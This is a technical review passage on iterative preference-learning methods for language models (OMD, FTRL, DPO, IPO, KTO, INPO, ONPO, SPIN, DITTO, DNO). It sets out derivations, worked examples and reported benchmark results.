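In online learning, a learner makes a decision in each of T rounds and receives feedback only after deciding. In this setting the decision in round t is a policy π_t, and the feedback is a reward r_t(y) for every answer y. (The formulas leave out the prompt x, because the argument is the same for each prompt.) The learner earns its policy's average reward, Σ π_t(y)·r_t(y), or ⟨π_t, r_t⟩ for short. Rewards can change unpredictably from round to round, so no method can guarantee a high total. Some methods can guarantee low regret, which compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight:

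Regret_T = max_π Σ_t ⟨π, r_t⟩ − Σ_t ⟨π_t, r_t⟩.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

The simplest strategy is to pick whichever answer has earned the most so far, but it can do very badly. Suppose there are two answers. The first earns 0.5 in round 1, the second earns 1 in round 2, the first earns 1 in round 3, and so on. From round 2 on, the leader is always the answer that earns nothing that round. Over T rounds, the strategy therefore earns almost nothing, while sticking to either answer would have earned about T/2.

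FTRL and OMD prevent such swings by penalising movement. FTRL looks at all the feedback so far and penalises distance from a fixed starting policy π_1:

π_{t+1} = argmax_π [ Σ_{s≤t} ⟨π, r_s⟩ − β·KL(π‖π_1) ].

OMD looks only at the newest feedback and penalises distance from the previous policy:

π_{t+1} = argmax_π [ ⟨π, r_t⟩ − β·KL(π‖π_t) ].

Other distances give other versions of OMD. With squared Euclidean distance, for instance, it becomes ordinary gradient ascent.

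With KL as the distance, this is the objective from which DPO starts, with r_t as the reward and π_t as the reference. Its solution is therefore the same kind of reweighting:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp( r_t(y)/β ),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". Applying the rule t times gives π_1(y)·exp( (r_1(y) + … + r_t(y))/β ), again after rescaling. That is exactly FTRL's solution. OMD keeps no old feedback, but its current policy contains the sum of all of it.

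OMD and FTRL match only if β is constant across rounds. Suppose one answer gets a reward of 1 in each of two rounds and another gets 0, with β = 1 in the first round and β = 2 in the second. OMD divides each reward by that round's β, so the first answer's log-odds against the second rise by 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. FTRL divides the total reward by the latest β, so they rise by (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The match between OMD and FTRL also requires rewards linear in the probabilities, as ⟨π, r_t⟩ is. For a curved loss, OMD uses only the slope at the current policy, whereas FTRL can use the loss itself. The SFT loss, −log π(y′), is strongly curved. If the corrected answer has probability 0.10, the slope is −10, so OMD with β = 1 treats the correction as a reward of 10 and raises the probability to 0.9996, while FTRL with the full loss raises it only to 0.48.

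OMD and FTRL differ in practice for neural networks, because training rarely reaches the exact solution. OMD carries the resulting errors into the next round, while FTRL can correct them because it returns to the original data each time.

### In what sense SFT on accumulated data is FTRL

DAgger's update minimises the summed SFT loss over all rounds so far, which makes it "follow the leader". The update has no regularisation term, so regularisation has to come from elsewhere. Without it, an unrestricted student trained on five corrections that all give the same answer would assign that answer probability 1, and its loss would be infinite if the next correction gave a different answer.

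Old data can supply the missing penalty. Suppose the training set also contains k outputs distributed like those of the initial model. Among n corrections, let n_y be the number that give answer y. The best fit is then

π(y) = ( n_y + k·π_1(y) ) / ( n + k ),

which is also what comes from adding the penalty k·KL(π_1‖π) to the loss on the corrections. With k = 10 and five corrections to an answer that started at 0.10, its probability rises to 0.40. LEAP's original demonstrations play roughly this role, since the initial policy learned from them and they stay in the dataset. A low learning rate has a similar effect.

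SFT on accumulated data is FTRL only fairly loosely, with the SFT loss replacing a linear reward and a forward KL divergence replacing the reverse one. But the labels "FTRL" and "OMD" can't explain why SFT beat DPO in LEAP, because the two rules give identical policies given the same linear feedback. The explanation must be in the loss, the data or the training.

### DPO's ideal optimum, with a fixed or a reset reference

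Suppose a judge compares answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for a reward r_t, the pairs cover every answer, there is unlimited data, and training reaches the minimum. The DPO loss is then lowest when the student's implied preferences match the judge's, that is, when

βρ(y′) − βρ(y) = r_t(y′) − r_t(y) for every pair,

where ρ is the log-ratio to the reference. The only policy that satisfies this is the reference reweighted by exp(r_t/β). If the reference is the previous round's policy, the result is the OMD step.

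In the three-answer example, the corrected answer starts with probability 0.10, the original with 0.60 and the other with 0.30. The corrected answer has reward 1 in every round, the others have reward 0, and β = 1. If the reference is reset to the current student before each round, each ideal round multiplies the corrected answer's odds by e, or about 2.72. With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimum, so the probabilities don't change after the first ideal round.

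| Corrected answer's probability | Reference reset each round | Reference fixed | Two anchors, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After round 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| After round 2 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After round 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| After many rounds | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Three rounds at β = 1, with the reference reset to the current model after each round, end at the same model as a single round at β = 1/3. A reported β therefore means little without the number of resets. Resetting also removes the anchor to the initial model, so nothing limits the total change even though each step is small.

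A second penalty restores the anchor. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, add a term −τ·KL(π‖π_1) to the objective and then take the OMD step on the whole. The slope of the new term pulls the policy back toward the initial one, and the update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp( r_t(y)/β ) · π_1(y)^(τ/β) · π_t(y)^(1 − τ/β).

(Their paper writes η for β.) Setting τ = 0 gives a full reset, and τ = β gives a fixed reference. For values in between, if the reward function stays fixed, the policy settles at π_1 reweighted by exp(r/τ). The end point therefore depends on τ, while β affects how quickly training reaches it. The last column of the table, with τ = 0.5, ends at 0.45, the same as one fixed-reference round with β = 0.5.

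### Corrections leave DPO without a finite optimum

In the first round of this example, DPO would stop at 0.23 only if the judge preferred the original answer in 27% of comparisons, because a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.73. A teacher who corrects an answer never prefers the original, so only an infinite reward gap fits these labels. The DPO loss therefore has no finite minimum on them for any β.

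What β still controls is how soon the push fades. For a pair whose log-ratios differ by g, the gradient weight is β·σ(−βg), which falls to 1% of β when g reaches 4.6/β. That is 4.6 for β = 1 and 46 for β = 0.1. (If the teacher preferred the original once in a hundred comparisons, the minimum would lie at exactly that gap.)

*Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes the consequence of one-way labels: DPO ignores its KL term and overfits the preference data. To avoid this, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its loss gives each pair a finite target:

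L_IPO = ( ρ(y′) − ρ(y) − 1/(2β) )².

The target difference between the log-ratios is 0.5 when β = 1 and 5 when β = 0.1. Exceeding the target raises the loss, so β controls the size of the change even when every label favours the same answer. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a synthetic test with a few possible answers in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

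IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a win rate. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives its ideal optimum as the reference policy reweighted by exp( P(y ≻ μ)/β ), where P(y ≻ μ) is how often y beats an answer drawn from μ, the distribution that supplied the training pairs. If the reference is the previous policy, this reweighting is an OMD step with the win rate as the reward.

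An answer's win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. Suppose answer A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B always beats C. If 80% of the sampled answers are C and 10% each are A and B, then A's win rate is 0.59 and B's is 0.89. IPO would favour B, although A beats B head to head. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed choice of μ avoids such reversals for every set of preferences. The same thing could happen with corrections if most of the originals are poor, because answers would then be rewarded for beating bad drafts.

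A finite target for each training pair also doesn't stop the rest of the student's behaviour from changing. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) tested models on common-sense and mathematics questions after preference training on unrelated conversations. Scores fell significantly under both DPO and IPO. Neither loss contains a term for text outside the preference pairs, so the KL penalty in the derivation restrains the student only indirectly on such text.

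Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, kept the DPO form and changed the label. Their reward is a win rate too, so two answers can differ by at most 1, and the label for the better one should be at most σ(1) = 0.73. They derive a loss with these soft labels whose ideal solution is the OMD step. Their practical version goes back to one-way labels, which match the soft ones only for an infinite reward gap. To reduce the mismatch, they raise β and keep only pairs with a clear difference in quality. (Their experiments, which set a teacher's answers against the student's own, belong to the next section.)

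### Limited coverage and unfinished training

Even where DPO has a finite optimum, preference pairs determine only the probability ratios between the answers they contain. Much of the probability can so end up on an answer that nobody judged, as in Yin and colleagues' example, and the result is then not the OMD step.

Rosset and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact step is at most a constant times C/N, where N is the number of pairs and C measures coverage. C is large when the log-ratios are wrong mainly on answers that the policies would give but the data rarely contains. The best pairs therefore come from near the step's target policy. Light corrections may suit this well, because y′ is better than what the student wrote and still close to it. Complete rewrites in a style the student would never use give little information about the answers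 it will produce.

The effect of stopping a round early depends on whether the reference is fixed or reset after each round. Suppose each round covers only half the remaining distance to its optimum, measured in log-odds. With a fixed reference, later rounds continue toward the same target, and the probability of the corrected answer rises from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.19 and then 0.21. With resets, each round sets a new target from wherever the last one stopped. The probability reaches 0.33 after three rounds, compared with 0.69 if every round had reached its optimum. The student still improves, but β alone no longer determines how far it moves in each round.

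Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the guarantee for exact steps still holds if every round ends within a certain KL divergence of the exact solution. For three rounds in the example, the limit is about 0.00008. To meet it, the first round would have to land within roughly half a percentage point of 0.23. This limit is strict, though meeting it is sufficient rather than necessary for the guarantee. They note that reinforcement-learning runs commonly take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new data.

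### KTO has no such optimum

KTO measures each output's log-ratio ρ against the reference point z0. Suppose a fraction p of the labels for an output are "desirable" and the rest "undesirable". Treating z0 as a constant, as training does, the average loss is

constant + [ (1 − p)·λ_U − p·λ_D ] · σ( β(ρ − z0) ).

The bracket doesn't depend on the policy, so the loss either always falls or always rises as ρ grows. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when ρ is as high as possible, whether an output is desirable 73% or 100% of the time. DPO has a finite optimum under some kinds of label noise, but KTO has none for any mixture of labels except an exact tie, where the loss is flat.

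When KTO uses the previous policy as its reference, its updates can still be small, because its gradient shrinks as ρ moves away from z0. Like OMD, it measures change from the previous policy. But its minimum does not have the form π_t·exp(r_t/β) for any reward r_t, so a regret guarantee for OMD doesn't carry over to KTO.

### INPO and ONPO

Much of the theory built on OMD treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose answer a judge prefers. This allows for cyclic preferences (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no reward function can represent. The goal is a Nash policy, one that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. In each round, the reward r_t(y) is the win rate of y against the current policy. This reward changes as the policy changes, so a guarantee that holds when rewards change is useful. If a policy plays against itself with low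 average regret, the average of its versions approaches a Nash policy.

Zhang and colleagues turned the two-anchor update into a trainable loss, INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation). Taking the logarithm of the update and comparing two answers removes the rescaling factor. Define

h(y, y′) = log( π(y)/π(y′) ) − (τ/β)·log( π_1(y)/π_1(y′) ) − (1 − τ/β)·log( π_t(y)/π_t(y′) ).

At the exact OMD step, h equals the difference between the two answers' win rates, divided by β. Estimating the win rates would take many comparisons per answer. INPO instead samples two answers from π_t, asks the judge which is better, and minimises

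( h(winner, loser) − 1/(2β) )².

The constant target works because its errors average out. An answer that wins 95% of its comparisons with the current policy gets the target +1/(2β) in 95% of cases and −1/(2β) in the other 5%. The average is 0.45/β, which equals the win rate minus one half, all divided by β, as the OMD step requires. The argument requires both answers to be independent samples from π_t. A pair containing a correction doesn't meet this condition because the teacher writes one of the answers. INPO's loss would still have a finite target on such pairs, but minimising it would no longer give the OMD step in general.

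Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the Nash policy at a rate of 1/√T, so halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds. They also prove a bound for the last policy, which is the one that developers use. If β grows each round as τ(t + 2)/2, the KL divergence between the Nash policy and the last one is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C is at least 1. With τ = 0.1 and three rounds, the bound is at least 800, which is too large to explain success after a few rounds. INPO still did well in experiments: a student based on Llama-3-8B won 42.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test, after an adjustment for answer length.

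Optimistic OMD speeds up convergence by guessing the next reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, use the latest reward as the guess, since the policy, and with it the win rates, should change little between rounds. Their method, ONPO, keeps an auxiliary policy and takes two steps from it, one on the observed reward and one on the guess. Combined, the steps give

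π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp( (2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y))/β ).

The newest reward counts twice, and the previous round's guess drops out. If win rates are rising or falling steadily, this anticipates the trend.

After T rounds, the error bound is 4√D/√T for plain OMD and 4√D/T for ONPO, where D is the largest KL divergence between the initial policy and any policy under consideration. The error is a difference between two win rates and can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With D = 4, the bound reaches 1 after 64 rounds for plain OMD and after 8 for ONPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO improved on the best competing method by a relative 21.2% with a Mistral student and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. ONPO has no penalty toward the initial model, and the paper's stated reason is that the small steps are sufficient. The guarantee applies to the average policy, and the last policy may not converge.

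Chen and colleagues show how that can go wrong by analysing repeated IPO with a reference that mixes the current and initial policies, which is the two-anchor update in another notation. With a full reset and cyclic preferences among three answers, the policy circles the Nash policy forever. In the notation used here, their sufficient condition for convergence reduces to a lower limit on τ, independent of β. If each answer in the cycle beats the next 80% of the time and all comparisons are on-policy, any τ above 0.26 is enough. Even a single teacher who always finds something to change could create a cycle by adding detail to A to get B, adding caveats to get C, and then trimming C back to A.

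When the preferences contain no cycles, a full reset leads to collapse, where all the probability ends up on the top-ranked answer. Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds of the update, without training any language models, for 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistently ordered sets of preferences. Each set covered four answers and was built from human ratings. On average, more resetting or larger steps gave stronger oscillations in the cyclic sets and less variety in the ordered ones. Collapse is fine for a function with one correct output but bad for a writing assistant.

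For agents, it also matters whether the judge compares single turns or whole conversations. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, extend the mirror-descent approach to whole conversations and prove convergence to a Nash policy when the policy can set every probability separately. They warn that judging single turns can mislead. For example, asking a user for more details looks worse than answering at once unless the judge sees how the conversation continues. LEAP's teacher corrected individual steps, though it had access to the full record of play.

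### Coverage, on-policy rounds and resets

Repeated rounds can help even when the reference stays fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study DPO with the initial model as the reference throughout and new pairs from the current student in each round. The target stays the same, but each round brings the student closer to it, so the next pairs are more informative. To reach an error of ε, the on-policy version needs about C·log(1/ε) pairs, where C again measures coverage. Any method limited to pairs from the initial model needs at least C/ε² pairs in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 4.6C against 10,000C. The result assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simplified class of policies, exact minimisation in each round and batches above a threshold size. In the worst case, this threshold grows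 exponentially with the distance to the target, and a smaller β increases that distance.

Huang and colleagues argue for resets. They measure the initial model's coverage by the average number of samples needed to see one optimal answer, which is 10 in the three-answer example. They construct a case where this number is at most 6, yet REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, takes exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward. REINFORCE changes an answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so it can raise the average reward by favouring a common, fairly good answer while a rare, excellent one almost disappears. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it must be weak for the student to improve much.

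An exact OMD step multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the best answer always gains probability relative to the rest. Resetting the reference each round lets β stay large enough to make each round easy, because the small steps add up. After T exact rounds, the average reward is within β·log(C)/T of the maximum. In the example, this bound is 0.77 after three rounds, and the true shortfall is 0.31. Huang and colleagues' full proofs cover a version of DPO that resets the reference and fits differences in numerical rewards, with policies that train only a final layer of weights over fixed features. They also warn that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse, but they infer this from the objective it shares with REINFORCE and do not prove it for DPO.

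The two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues study how fast a student can reach the optimum for a given β, while Huang and colleagues study how it can approach the highest possible reward. With a fixed reference, approaching that reward would require a very small β.

The student can't learn from on-policy rounds about answers it never samples, with or without resets. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a case in which INPO makes no real progress until the number of samples is exponential in 1/τ. Their bound is trivial at τ = 0.1 but runs to billions of samples at τ = 0.01. Their remedy adds an SFT-like term on the student's own recent samples and a second policy that searches for informative opponents. A teacher's corrections could serve a similar purpose, because they add good answers that the student would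 rarely have found itself. However, the one-way labels and outside text in these correction pairs break the conditions for an exact OMD step.

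## Teacher answers set against the student's own over several rounds

A teacher can create a preference pair by writing its own answer to a prompt, which the student learns to prefer to an answer it has just sampled itself. (CLAIR, the subject of the next section, compares such pairs with ones in which the teacher revises the student's draft.) Three systems repeat this over several rounds. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which always prefers the teacher's answer. *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which works with a handful of examples from one person. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, has a judge score the answers, so the student's answer can also be preferred.

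| | SPIN | DITTO | DNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Teacher's fixed answer | Demonstration, or sometimes a later student's sample | High-scoring answer from teacher or student |
| Rejected | Student's sample | Sample from the current or an earlier student | Clearly lower-scoring answer |
| Reference | Reset each round | Fixed after a short SFT stage | Reset each round |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | Slightly worse than no further training | 9 to 15 points behind | Barely better than no further training |

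### SPIN and the teacher's distribution

SPIN starts from a student that has already had SFT on a set of demonstrations, and reuses those demonstrations. In each round, the student answers the prompts and then trains with the DPO loss, with a copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference model. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the preferred answer and the student's sample as the rejected one, without checking which is better.

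The loss has a finite optimum here if the teacher and the student can both give any of the answers. Let q be the teacher's distribution and π_t the student's. For two answers a and b, the pair that prefers a turns up with probability q(a)·π_t(b), and the pair that prefers b with probability q(b)·π_t(a). The loss on the two together is lowest when

β·( ρ(a) − ρ(b) ) = log( q(a)/π_t(a) ) − log( q(b)/π_t(b) ),

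so the ideal result of a round is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · ( q(y)/π_t(y) )^(1/β).

This is a mirror-descent step with log(q/π_t) as the reward. Once the student matches the teacher, each pair of answers is equally likely to appear in either order. The reward is then zero for every answer, so further training doesn't change the student. The ideal end point is therefore the teacher's distribution, as it is for SFT, and Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the student can perform.

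Suppose the student gives the three answers of the earlier example probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 1, one ideal round takes the student exactly to the teacher's distribution. With β = 5, it covers a fifth of the distance in log-odds, and the first answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.17. With β = 0.1, it moves the student ten times the distance and puts almost all the probability on the first answer. The next ideal round would then put almost all of it on the second. Each ideal round multiplies the remaining log-odds gap by 1 − 1/β, so the student converges to the teacher only if β is above 0.5.

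The actual runs used β = 0.1 for three of the four rounds and improved steadily, so they can't have come close to this optimum. The low learning rate and short training must have limited the steps. The data also differed from the theory, because each prompt had only one demonstration. That demonstration never appeared as a rejected answer unless the student happened to reproduce it, so the pairs for a single prompt set no finite target.

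### What SPIN gained over more SFT

The student was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI models generated, so SPIN distilled one model into another, although the paper describes the data as human. Each round used the same 50,000 prompts. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2. One more epoch (a full pass over the data) of SFT on all 200,000 dialogues instead lowered the score from 58.1 to 57.2. DPO on 62,000 new pairs, with preferences from GPT-4, reached 61.3.

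More than three quarters of SPIN's gain came from two of the six tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On a question about how people commute in Southampton, the starting model invented a percentage for each form of transport, while the demonstration began with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round, the student began with the same disclaimer and gave no percentages. After three rounds, however, it began an answer about the economy of Horsham with the disclaimer, then gave growth forecasts to one decimal place. The student seems to have learned the wording of the disclaimer more easily than it learned to leave out figures it had no data for.

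The comparison with SFT is less informative than it looks because the student had already trained on these dialogues. Another pass of SFT added no new data, whereas SPIN added fresh samples of the student's own mistakes. SPIN therefore improved the student more than repeating SFT on the old demonstrations did. SFT would be at less of a disadvantage with corrections the student had never seen.

SPIN's gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2 in the next three. A student approaching its teacher would produce this pattern, but so would the changes in hyperparameters between rounds. The researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second round and raised β from 0.1 to 5 for the last. At β = 5, a pair's gradient weight falls to 1% of β once the log-ratios differ by 0.9, whereas at β = 0.1 they must differ by 46, so the last round could hardly have changed the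 student much.

Chen, Deng and colleagues also tried training for longer on the first round's pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and further epochs never reached the second round's score. They concluded that new rounds are necessary. But a new round brings fresh samples and a new reference, and it also doubles the data because SPIN keeps the previous round's pairs.

### DITTO's three kinds of pair

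DITTO can adapt a model to one person's writing with fewer than ten demonstrations, which can be the person's own texts or edited model outputs. SFT on so few texts soon overfits. DITTO builds a larger dataset by sampling many answers from the student and ranking them all below the person's own text.

Training begins with a few steps of SFT on the demonstrations, and the resulting model remains the reference throughout. The student then alternates between sampling new answers and training on pairs with DPO. Each batch contains a fixed mixture:

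- 70% of the pairs prefer a demonstration to a sample from the current student.
- 20% prefer a demonstration to a sample from an earlier round, which discourages a return to old habits.
- 10% prefer a later student's sample to an earlier student's.

The last kind of comparison gives the student some preferred texts besides the demonstrations, so that training doesn't lower the probability of everything else. It assumes that the student improves every round, which Shaikh and colleagues found was usually true but can't guarantee.

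DITTO is derived from online imitation learning, which trains a reward function and a policy together. The reward function is trained to score the expert's behaviour above the policy's latest behaviour, and the policy is trained to get high reward while staying near a reference. The substitution used to derive DPO reduces these two problems to the DPO loss on a dataset that changes with the student. DITTO assumes that the student's behaviour is worse than the demonstrations, so unlike DAgger it doesn't need a teacher to label that behaviour.

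The paper argues that the student can surpass the demonstrator, which SFT has no means of doing. Let π̂ be the trained student, π* the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and J* the maximum. The student earns more reward than the demonstrations if

J* − (average reward of the demonstrations) > β·KL(π̂‖π*) − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

But any policy π̂ falls short of J* by exactly β·KL(π̂‖π*), so this condition only restates the conclusion and doesn't help predict when a student will do better than its examples.

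### DITTO against SFT and SPIN

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for each of 20 authors, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs read more like the author's writing. In a user study, 16 people each supplied four emails and compared the methods' outputs on new tasks. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

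| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | not tested |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 72.1% |

DITTO beat SFT in all three settings, and participants in the user study ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4. On emails and blogs, two of the ten authors account for more than half of DITTO's lead. SFT's win rate ranged from 18% to 86% across authors, while DITTO's stayed between 58% and 82%. DITTO also trained for much longer, taking about 15 minutes on seven demonstrations compared with two minutes for SFT.

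SPIN started from the SFT model but did worse than SFT on both sets of authors. Its resets and reliance on the newest samples may work better with tens of thousands of demonstrations than with seven.

The user study comes close to learning from corrections, because participants could edit a draft from GPT-4 and typically changed nearly half of it. But DITTO did not train on the drafts, since its rejected answers came from the Mistral student. Comparing each draft with its edited version would have shown what the person objected to, whereas DITTO's pairs show only how the student's writing differs from the person's.

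One of the researchers also labelled 500 ordinary preference pairs, in which the student had written both answers. DPO on these pairs performed worse than DITTO on four demonstrations, because neither answer in a typical pair resembled the researcher's writing. The test involved one person and 20 comparisons per model, but the explanation is convincing because a person's choice between two unsuitable answers gives little information about the answer they want.

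### Direct Nash Optimization's pairs

SPIN's labels become less reliable as the student improves, because some of its answers will be better than the teacher's. Rosset and colleagues therefore had GPT-4-Turbo act as both teacher and judge. Their student, Orca-2.5, was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT on Microsoft's Orca data. In each of three rounds, they used a different third of 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

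In every round, the student writes five answers to each prompt. GPT-4-Turbo scores them side by side with its own answer on a 6-point scale. A preferred answer must score at least 5 and beat the rejected one by two points, or by one point if the student wrote it. The student trains for one epoch on these pairs and a smaller number from earlier rounds, with the previous round's model as the reference.

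A separate test with offline DPO (DPO on a fixed dataset) supported requiring a large gap. After one epoch of training, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 11.6% with the 42,000 clearest UltraFeedback pairs and 9.6% with all 63,000.

The next table compares the main runs. The win rate is against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo also as the judge. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions, scored from 1 to 10.

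| Training | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| More SFT on Orca data | 15.9% | 8.2% | 1,058 | 7.13 |
| SFT on GPT-4-Turbo's answers | 11.6% | 8.0% | 1,420 | 6.92 |
| Offline DPO | 19.5% | 18.2% | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN-style, three rounds | 16.2% | 16.1% | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO, teacher-preferred pairs only | 21.6% | 19.2% | 1,795 | 7.46 |
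| DNO's pairs in one shuffled pass | 18.6% | 18.3% | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.6% | 25.0% | 2,228 | 7.48 |

SFT on the teacher's answers did poorly, and Rosset and colleagues conclude that a student learns more from the difference between two answers than from the better answer alone. But DNO and offline DPO also used GPT-4's judgements of quality, which SFT did not. The SPIN-style run is a fairer comparison because it used only the teacher's texts and the student's own samples. It beat SFT on the teacher's answers by 4.6 points after the length adjustment, but was level with further SFT on the original Orca data.

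Tuning could account for some of the remaining difference. The paper gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for most preference runs and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT, whereas in LEAP, SFT had the higher rate. The method with the higher rate won in both papers, and neither reports how the results change with the rate. Different losses can need different rates, so this doesn't prove that either comparison was unfair.

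The benefit of allowing the student's answer to be the preferred one also depends on the measure. Full DNO beat the version with only teacher-preferred pairs by 5.8 points on raw win rate, but by only 1.0 point after the length adjustment, which is too small a lead to rely on with 805 prompts. Discarding SPIN's doubtful labels seems to have helped more, since the teacher-preferred version beat the SPIN-style run by 5.4 length-adjusted points.

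### How the student changed from round to round

As the student improved over DNO's training rounds, its answers increasingly replaced the teacher's as the preferred ones. In the first round, the teacher's answer was preferred to the student's in half of the new pairs, and the student's to the teacher's in 7%. By the third round, the shares were 14% and 64%, so distillation had largely given way to self-training under a judge. The reversal is exaggerated because the student's answers needed a smaller margin to be preferred, but the student's average score also rose from 3.46 to 5.25, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 4.99 to 4.59.

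The student's answers to the training prompts averaged 162 words at the start, 671 after one round and 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues call the jump to 671 wasted computation and regret that they could not control it better.

The rounds had mixed effects on other abilities. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 65.2% to 66.8%, 67.1% and 67.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 57.2%, 56.2% and 54.2%. In the SPIN-style run, it fell to 44.8%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 26.8% to 39.0% in the original SPIN experiments, so the same method can help a student that is weak at mathematics and harm one that is stronger.

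DNO's theory guarantees steady improvement only as measured by the judge's preferences. An exact step chooses the policy π that maximises its win rate against the previous policy π_t, minus β·KL(π‖π_t). Keeping the previous policy would give a win rate of one half and no penalty, so the new policy must win at least 0.5 + β·KL(π‖π_t) of the comparisons. This does not guarantee better mathematics, and the student can win with longer answers if the judge prefers them.

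A larger experiment used about 100,000 new prompts in each of six rounds:

| Round | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 10.7% | 2,795 | 6.53 |
| 2 | 14.6% | 16.9% | 2,782 | 7.42 |
| 3 | 21.8% | 26.7% | 2,539 | 7.21 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 29.1% | 3,033 | 7.24 |
| 5 | 32.1% | 35.0% | 2,856 | 6.75 |
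| 6 | 33.1% | 34.4% | 2,683 | 6.97 |

In the first round, the raw win rate rose while the length-adjusted one fell, so the apparent gain came from longer answers. The later gains were real by this judge's standards, because the adjusted win rate more than tripled after the first round while answers did not get longer overall. Improvement had almost stopped by the sixth round. The MT-Bench score peaked in the second round and ended close to where it began, but the test is noisy because it has only 80 questions.

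Scores rose on the judge's own test while others stalled or fell, which suggests that the student was partly learning GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. Each round also inherits any mistakes in the previous round's scoring. The researchers note that the only fix is to repeat the faulty round, which costs roughly $34,000 for the scoring alone.

### Fresh samples or a reset reference

A new round usually brings both fresh samples and a new reference, so a gain could come from either. DITTO's ablations (runs that each change one part of the method) separate the two. On the emails and blogs, the full method had a win rate of 70.1%. The rate fell to 57.3% when Shaikh and colleagues drew all the student's samples at the start rather than each round, and to 45.8% when they kept the fresh samples but replaced the reference each round. Removing the comparisons with earlier students' samples lowered the win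 rate less.

DITTO's win rate dipped slightly in the second round, but by the fourth it was about a third higher than in the first, so repeated rounds can improve results with a fixed reference.

DNO's one-pass run supports the opposite conclusion. Rosset and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from three rounds together and trained the initial model on them once. The adjusted win rate was 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for the original sequence, so the sequence added something beyond the pairs themselves. The gain could come from the resets, or from the order, since the pairs from later rounds contain samples from students that the initial model does not yet resemble.

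Neither test adjusted β. As the previous section showed, three ideal rounds with resets move the student as far as one round with a third of the β. DITTO's run with resets may therefore have moved the student too far, and DNO's single pass may not have moved it far enough. Trying a larger β for DITTO and a smaller one for DNO would have tested this.

The teacher's signal could also explain why resets work better in some systems than in others. In SPIN's theory, the reward log(q/π_t) shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, so resets do not push the student past the target if β is large enough. When seven demonstrations always win, training keeps pushing the student towards them until it has nearly memorised them. A teacher who corrects every draft, even the good ones, creates the same problem.

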